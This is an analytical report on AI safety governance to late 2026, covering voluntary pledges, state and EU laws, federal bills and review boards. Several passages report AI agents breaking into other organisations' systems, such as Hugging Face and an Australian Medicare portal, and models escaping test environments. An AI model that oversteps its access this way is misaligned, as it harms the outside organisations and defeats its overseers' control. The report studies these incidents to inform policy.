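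Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It loosely followed the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. As models became more capable, they would move to higher levels with stricter safeguards. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place in time, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Except in an extreme emergency, this promise did not depend on what other companies did.

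In October 2024, Anthropic revised its safety pledge to make an exception for competition. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would then add little to the overall risk.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now plans to delay development only if it is ahead in the AI race and its leaders think the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promised to disclose more by publishing a roadmap of its safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts would review some of these reports.

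Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would find it harder to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

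Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company probably could not achieve the strictest security levels without government help. Anthropic had hoped in 2023 that its policy would encourage governments to make rules for everyone, but they had moved slowly.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had seen a draft of the new policy. He welcomed the extra disclosure but took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

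Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, but every leading developer could use it. If each company will stop only when it is clearly ahead, and each judges for itself whether it is, then probably none will stop. This is a good reason for a rule that binds all of them at once. It also suggests that one company's promise to pause on its own was never likely to last once keeping it became expensive.

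Staff, customers and officials may have trusted Anthropic partly because of the old promise, but none of them could veto its removal. Under the Bangladesh Accord, by contrast, a brand could not rewrite its obligations on its own, because unions had also signed the contract.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In mid-2026, several companies admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Duball says that incident started the latest push for safety measures. He also cites a *New York Times* report that months earlier OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models.

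OpenAI now faces a class action in a California court over the Hugging Face breach. The claimants rely on a state law against computer intrusion and argue that OpenAI can't use the agent's autonomy as a defense. If they win, ordinary law will have imposed a cost that none of the safety pledges could. They still have to prove their case, and a lawsuit comes too late to prevent the first breach.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to the trade publication Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher rules for AI.

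Other companies were involved besides OpenAI. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta also disclosed an incident. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) says Google was involved too. By mid-October, OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, *Fortune* reported.

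Many of these incidents happened while companies were testing their models, which exposes a gap in the earlier pledges. Those pledges mostly treated testing as a safeguard to complete before release, but an agent with internet access can harm outsiders during the test itself. A company could therefore test a model as promised and still cause the kind of harm the tests were meant to prevent.

The Medicare case also shows how hard it can be to prove that a company broke a vague promise. In 2023 OpenAI committed to share information about risks with governments and other companies. But it made that commitment to the White House, and the commitment did not clearly require it to tell a foreign government about an incident within any fixed time. Even if a three-month delay was unreasonable, it is hard to say that OpenAI broke the pledge.

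New Vision reports that on 21 September more than 20 governments, including Germany and Canada, issued a declaration in favour of compulsory tests and outside reviews for the strongest models. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not sign. Most of the leading developers are based in two of those countries, so the declaration had little direct effect on them.

### A voluntary framework that stayed private

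President Trump had already signed an executive order that June providing for government review of advanced models. Participation was voluntary, and the order created no licensing or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies at the White House to settle the details of the framework. The administration then declined to publish it, which made smaller AI companies unhappy. Secrecy makes a voluntary commitment much less useful, because outsiders can't criticise a company for breaking a promise they haven't read, and a developer that wasn't at the meeting can't easily copy the practice.

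It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement was. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, points out that in June the administration had applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. The order did not require other developers to agree to the review, but they may have done so partly because they now knew the government could take a product off the market.

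### The accord of 29 September

The next pledge was public and very short. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’* that Meta head Mark Zuckerberg proposed it and circulated a draft. The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Nvidia head Jensen Huang helped win over other executives.

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September. Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in a post. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

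webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack other systems "in unintended ways".
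2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" but says the signatories will carry them out regardless.

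The accord requires an outsider to check the company's controls, which is an important improvement on the earlier pledges. The Seoul text left that to each company. A board committee may also help, because it gives the auditor someone to report to who doesn't run the model's development.

But the company decides what its controls are intended to do, and the auditor checks only whether they do it. A developer with modest controls that work reliably could get a good report. Responsible Care's auditors had much the same job, and researchers found no detectable fall in pollution or accidents after their audits became compulsory.

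Under the four layers, each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became far more honest when someone other than the company they audited chose and paid them. The text does not require the company to publish the auditor's findings, whereas the Bangladesh inspectors had to publish their reports.

The accord is weaker than the Seoul text on the most difficult question because it contains no promise to hold back a model that the company can't make safe. Companies only have to fix the problems they or their auditors identify, and the accord does not specify what happens to the model in the meantime.

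Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted by New Vision, asked who would punish companies that did not comply with the accord, and said an audit would not stop incidents like those of the summer. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers. A public promise may still have some legal weight if a company advertises its safety and then breaks the promise, but a regulator or a claimant would have to argue that case under existing law.

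### The deadlines of December 2026

The accord set no dates. On 3 December the White House published a list of deadlines that the six signatories had agreed with its AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan sets out the deadlines. The list names SpaceX, which now owns xAI, instead of xAI.

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
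| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Put minimum internal standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The deadlines are therefore better understood as dates attached to a voluntary pledge.

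The dates still make the accord more useful. By early January, outsiders should be able to find out whether all six companies have hired an auditor and announced a roadmap. Wang and colleagues found this kind of precise commitment missing in 2023. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditors are competent or have enough access. The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors' work, and they only have to "aim" to meet the date for the board meeting.

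The order of the tasks is also slightly odd, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place. This could work well if the auditors help expose gaps in the standards, but some auditors could also sign contracts before anyone has decided what they will audit.

That week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed another pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting hosted by King Charles III in Scotland. The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remains under human control. Few companies would object to these terms, and it would be difficult to prove that a company had broken them.

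### The case for pledges

Companies can agree on pledges quickly. The 2023 commitments came about two months after executives first met with the president, and the September accord came about a week after Zuckerberg spoke with the Speaker. By contrast, the United Nations has been negotiating its treaty on business and human rights since 2014. Speed is especially valuable in AI because a rule could be out of date before a legislature finishes writing it.

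Companies also know things that legislators don't, because they have the models, the people who test them and the records of what went wrong. When nobody yet knows the best way to measure a dangerous ability, it may be sensible to let several companies try different methods. Anthropic, for example, had difficulty with its own thresholds. If a statute had fixed those thresholds in 2023, every developer might have spent years running tests that didn't give clear answers.

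Pledges can also serve as drafts for later law. The first frontier safety frameworks were voluntary, and some statutes now require large developers to have one. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* favours this route but warns that voluntary measures were "never meant to be a permanent solution".

Londono (2026) is more content with self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

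### The case against them

The lack of a penalty matters most when keeping a promise would hurt a company's business. Hiring an auditor costs a large AI company very little, but holding back its best model for six months could lose it customers, investors and its competitive position. The experience of clothing brands and chemical companies suggests that voluntary codes work better for the first kind of promise than for the second, and so far the AI pledges fit that pattern. Anthropic, for example, dropped its commitment to pause but agreed to publish more about its risks.

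Companies can also revise a pledge without anyone else's agreement. This lets them correct mistakes but also escape obligations, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which they are doing. Requiring notice and a public explanation before any change takes effect would partly remedy this. A company could still weaken its policy, but critics could respond while the old one was in force.

Relying on companies' expertise also has a drawback. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, warns that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards used to measure their systems. A company has an obvious reason to choose standards it can already meet. Regulators will probably need companies' technical knowledge, but they can ask for it without letting companies decide how much risk the public should accept.

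A pledge also does not bind companies that refuse to sign it. Microsoft and Amazon did not join the September accord, although both had made the White House commitments in 2023. Even a signatory that wants to keep its word may find it hard if a competitor has promised nothing.

Finally, a pledge can take the place of a law, as some critics of industry codes have long feared. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and a frontier AI bill stalled in the Senate on the day he signed the accord. Congress was already at an impasse, so the timing is not good evidence that the accord stopped the bill. But the accord gave opponents of legislation something to cite. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes the president calling it "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection". Those descriptions overstate the accord, which is one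 page long and has no penalties.

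## Laws and bills on frontier AI

California's SB 53, the first American state law on frontier AI safety, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that start to apply in 2027, and the European Union regulates general-purpose models under its AI Act. None of these laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. Congress has passed nothing comparable, though senators have discussed a bill that would let the federal government block a release.

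### The three state laws

The laws of California, New York and Illinois share most of their text. All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

The laws cover only "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the California text, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The laws would not cover a model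 that wrongly rejected thousands of loan applications, however much harm it did.

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using a model inside the company. California's large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months. This partly fills a gap in the voluntary pledges, which mostly dealt with what a company does before release.

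| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | All general-purpose models, with extra duties generally above 10^25 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
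| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Who can seek or impose the main fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Approval before release | No | No | No | No |

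The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is milder than the one Governor Kathy Hochul first signed. She signed the first version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final version, which she signed in March 2026, dropped a ban on large developers releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

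New York added a filing requirement that California lacks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement of its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The requirement is a little like a licence, except that the regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, does not judge whether the model is safe. Illinois has a similar requirement.

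All three states define a reportable incident narrowly. A developer must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It must also report any harm large enough to count as catastrophic, and any case, outside a test, where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another organisation's database and copied its records, the incident would often meet none of these conditions. So the laws might not have required companies to report many of the break-ins of 2026, even if all three had been in force.

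Some developers have duties but face no fine for ignoring them. A company that trains a frontier model and earns less than $500 million a year must publish basic information about the model and report critical incidents, but the main fines in all three laws apply only to large developers.

California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, while New York's law does not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both states require large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers, update them monthly on any investigation and share their reports with directors every quarter. Employees are often the only people who could know that a company skipped a test. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who found a problem while doing other work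 would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Since August 2025 developers of new models have generally had to document how they built them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy.

The developer of a model that poses a "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

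Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A signatory to that chapter must write a safety framework much like those the state laws require. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, generally before release, but it doesn't have to wait for approval.

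The code has legal backing that Responsible Care lacked, because Meta, which did not sign it, must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it complies.

The European penalties are also much larger. For a company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion, 3 per cent is €300 million, about a hundred times the highest fine for a single violation in any of the three states. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power may worry a developer more than the fine, just as a drug maker may fear losing the use of its trial data more than a penalty. Under the act, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

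### How a company's own policy becomes binding

The state laws make an existing voluntary practice enforceable without replacing it. The developer writes its own framework on the subjects listed in the law, publishes it and must then follow it. If it doesn't, the attorney general can sue for a fine. A large developer also may not make materially false statements about its compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

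Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If the developer skipped the test in 2025 to release a model before a rival, it mainly risked bad publicity. In California it now also risks a fine of up to $1 million, and potentially a second fine if it falsely told the public that it ran the test.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. This approach makes sense when companies know more than legislators and the technology changes quickly. According to the report, early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

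But the state laws let a developer amend the framework that binds it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and did not prevent the change. Anthropic had also written a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company can therefore keep its most ambitious promises out of the text the state can enforce.

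The threat of a fine may also encourage vague wording, since a promise to "consider appropriate testing" is harder to enforce than a promise to run a named test before every release.

New York's law may do slightly more to prevent this. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them only to describe how they "approach" it. New York's new office can also issue rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), though how much this helps will depend on how it uses that power.

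There is little public evidence so far on how well the laws work. New York and Illinois cannot yet enforce theirs, and California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. California's first annual summary of incidents, which will not name companies, is due by 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders can compare a company's framework with its published reports on its models, but they cannot see what it has told the state.

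Enforcement also depends heavily on one official in each state, because only the attorney general can sue for the main fines. By contrast, the toxic-release law of 1986 lets private citizens sue a company that fails to file its report. An attorney general with few technical staff may struggle to prove that a developer ran a test badly.

### Outside checks in Illinois and California

Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires an outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to the technology news site MeriTalk, so outside audits had support in both parties.

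According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to examine its internal controls and its compliance with the law. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and the auditor's report must explain any failures and recommend improvements. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

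The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an official text from before final passage, gives more detail on the auditor's independence. Neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted versions of the company's published documents. To protect its secrets, the company could require the auditor to read them on its premises and could restrict note-taking.

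These terms are stricter than those of the White House accord of September 2026, which does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that led to false reports in the Gujarat pollution experiment. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer with low standards could therefore pass every year. The audit is more likely to catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run, which the attorney general might never discover alone.

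On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess the safety of AI systems, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. GovBuddy's *SB 813* gives the deadline as 1 January 2028. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

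*SB 813 (McNerney)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill, which would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards. The minimum standards would have been used to test compliance with state law, and the advanced standards to recognise systems that went well beyond it. Lawmakers removed the commission and its standards on 24 August. They also made clear that no developer would have to hire a verifier to operate in California. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed these changes but still thought it was too early for a state to regulate verifiers.

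The California laws could still make it easier to find competent auditors. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an auditor, and they could choose one from California's register. The timing is less helpful for the companies that signed the September accord, because they agreed to engage auditors by the end of 2026, a year before California's deadline for deciding who is qualified to verify an AI system.

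Paying for a thorough investigation may also be difficult. METR's investigation of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in computing credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. That sum is small for a large developer but could be a serious expense for a research organisation. An investigator who needs a company's help to afford the work may also find it harder to criticise that company.

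From 2027, New York and Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the states' frontier AI laws. A state could use a similar charge to pay auditors, which would be closer to the system that worked in Gujarat.

At least one leading developer now supports mandatory outside checks. In 2024 Anthropic expected that third-party testing would eventually become a legal requirement, but said that nobody yet knew which standards to use. The Assembly committee quotes a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further. Amodei wanted qualified outsiders to test models above a computing threshold for four dangers:

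- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control;
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fell short of high safety standards. His argument is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause, because a law would restrict its rivals too.

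### California's November 2026 proposals

On 18 November 2026 the California government published recommendations for stricter rules. They are only proposals and do not bind anyone. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

- have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies;
- require independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment;
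- expand incident reporting;
- require companies to have a verified way to shut down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The first two would fix the main weakness of SB 53. A company could no longer comply by following an undemanding framework, and an independent party would test its models. The state would also need to know enough to write good standards, a need SB 53 largely avoided by leaving the details to companies.

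A shutdown order could work well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. It would be much less useful for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot switch off other people's copies.

Limits on recursive self-improvement would probably be the hardest to enforce. Companies already use AI in their research, so the state would have to decide how much automation to allow. It would then need to inspect work inside companies before there is any product to examine.

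The proposals are a considerable change for Newsom, who in 2024 vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire auditors every year. The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will largely decide whether any of this becomes law.

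### Executive orders and bills in Washington

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and directed officials to make some broadband funding depend on a state's AI laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days later. In March 2026, the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws.

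The June 2026 order on frontier models relies on voluntary reviews, but several proposals in Congress would create binding duties.

| Proposal | Main terms | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Published safety frameworks; fines of up to $1 million a day; a three-year override of state laws on AI development | Discussion draft released in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal minimum requirements for frameworks; licensed outside verifiers for the very largest developers | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and sent to two House committees |
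| Senate draft by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | A duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophes; a federal power to block releases; an override of state AI laws | Talks stalled by 29 September 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Sponsors pressed for a vote in September 2026 |
| Lieu–Moran bill | A "kill switch" that a person can activate | Sponsors were promoting it in September 2026 |

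*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a bill that combines parts of the state laws with stronger federal oversight. Large developers would still write and publish their own frameworks, but an official at the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for them. The department would also license the outside verifiers. Licensing could stop developers from choosing unqualified verifiers, though developers would still do the hiring. Three Republicans and three Democrats are sponsoring the bill.

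The Senate draft would give the government more direct control over releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. A release could apparently go ahead unless the government intervened, unlike a study that needs an IRB's approval, so the power would be useful only if officials learned about a dangerous model in time.

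Who tests the models therefore matters, and it was one of the main disputes in the talks. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. Without such tests, officials deciding whether to block a model might have to rely on evidence from the company that wanted to release it.

Pressure on Congress grew in September after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about the dangers of their companies' products. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several joint efforts by Republicans and Democrats. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November election, and he argued against burdensome rules that could slow American innovation.

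*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that the two parties had not agreed on the bill and that the committee could take it up only after the election.

On the same day, Cruz blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat. Warner had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Cruz's objection is therefore little indication of how many senators supported the bill. An ordinary vote would have been difficult too, because most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate.

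Congress had still not created a binding oversight system for frontier AI when California published its proposals in mid-November. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Should federal law override the states?

Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for the whole country. A developer that operates in California, New York and Illinois will have to deal with different agencies, reporting deadlines and audit requirements. If many more states passed their own laws, developers could spend more on keeping track of them without making models any safer.

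For frontier safety, though, the burden is still fairly small because the three laws are similar. According to Dougherty (2026), state lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws have already effectively created a national standard. This resembles Vogel's "California effect", since a developer is unlikely to give up such a large market to avoid publishing a safety framework.

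The House discussion draft shows that a bill can preempt state laws without weakening penalties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have made safety frameworks a federal requirement, with liability of up to $1 million a day. A violation lasting 90 days could therefore have cost a company up to $90 million. According to a document from one sponsor's office, state attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the new federal standards.

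The draft would have restricted future state rules more than existing ones. It would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. California could therefore have struggled to limit recursive self-improvement or require safety tests during training, at least for the three years the override would have lasted. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum. Supporters of the recombinant DNA bills disagreed in 1977 over the same question of whether states could set stricter rules than the federal government.

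The state laws already offer a milder way to avoid duplication. California and New York may let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following federal standards that are at least as strict. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal standards must also require outside audits at least as rigorous as those Illinois requires. A company could then follow one set of rules, and the states could still act if the federal government later weakened its standards.

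## Review boards for AI research and model releases

The September 2026 accord requires each company that signed it to have an independent board committee, but does not give that committee the power of an institutional review board (IRB) to keep work from starting. Existing IRBs rarely review frontier models. Stanford University, Google, DeepMind and OpenAI have each tried to build a review body for AI, and the powers of these bodies differ greatly.

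### Why IRBs seldom reach frontier models

The Common Rule applies mainly to research with federal support, which frontier developers don't need. Releasing a product usually doesn't count as research under the rule. Even at universities, most AI projects fall outside it. Since 1981 the rules have defined a human subject as a living individual "about whom" a researcher obtains data, according to the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*. A team that trains a model on public text is studying an algorithm, not the people who wrote the text. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that Stanford's IRB takes this view.

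When a board does review an AI study, it can't consider what others might later do with the results. Under the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If researchers paid volunteers to test whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, the board would check the volunteers' safety, privacy and consent, but would have to ignore the chance that the findings could help someone make a weapon.

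The clause has a sensible purpose. The regulation's example is the effect of research on public policy, and without some limit a board could block a study of policing because its members disliked the policies it might support. Deleting the clause would give boards that power over AI research too. It would be safer to list a few severe harms that boards must consider and leave the rest of the clause in place.

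### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Bernstein and colleagues set up a separate panel to cover what the IRB could not. A Stanford institute that funds AI research agreed to withhold grants until applicants had completed the panel's review. Applicants described the risks their project posed to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and explained how they would design the project to reduce those risks.

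The institute first chose proposals on their merits. At least two panel members then read each one and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The panel's faculty came from fields such as computer science, medicine and philosophy. Members could ask for changes and, as a last resort, recommend against funding, but the institute made the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a further response on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. One team wanted to build an AI tutor that would keep students learning for longer. The panel warned that the tutor might concentrate on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out. The team promised to work with experts on educational equity. To avoid displacing teachers, it also agreed to design the tutor for use with a teacher in the room.

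Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. Of the respondents, 58 per cent said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. In interviews, only four of the 16 researchers could name something specific they had changed, though six others said their work was still at an early stage.

These results are encouraging for a cheap process, but they rely on researchers' self-reports, and a few of the researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The panel also had little influence over what happened after publication. For example, a team developing workplace stress sensors could not stop an employer from using them to spy on staff, and could only promise to explain in every paper why its privacy protections were important.

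Stanford's panel tied review to grant money, as the NIH did in 1966. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie it to another resource, such as permission to hire. Computing time might work better at a frontier developer, because nobody can train a large model without it.

### Boards inside AI companies

In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders it had chosen. The council was to meet four times that year and could only give advice. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, mainly over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before its first meeting.

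DeepMind, Google's AI lab, used its own senior staff instead. Its internal review committee, now called the Responsibility and Safety Council, examines research projects and releases. Before DeepMind released AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, it consulted more than 30 outside experts on biosecurity and other questions. Executives chair the council, whose role Google describes as evaluating and advising. Such a committee may well improve a project, but it is not independent of the managers who want the release. DeepMind doesn't routinely publish the council's decisions, so outsiders can't tell how often it objects.

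OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has much stronger powers on paper. Chief executive Sam Altman sat on it when it began in 2024 but left later that year. It then became an independent oversight body that could delay releases, according to The Decoder, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit company under the control of a nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI met certain conditions. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), directors may not consider investors' financial interests when they decide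 safety matters. State officials negotiated these terms, so OpenAI would find them harder to drop than Anthropic found its promise to pause.

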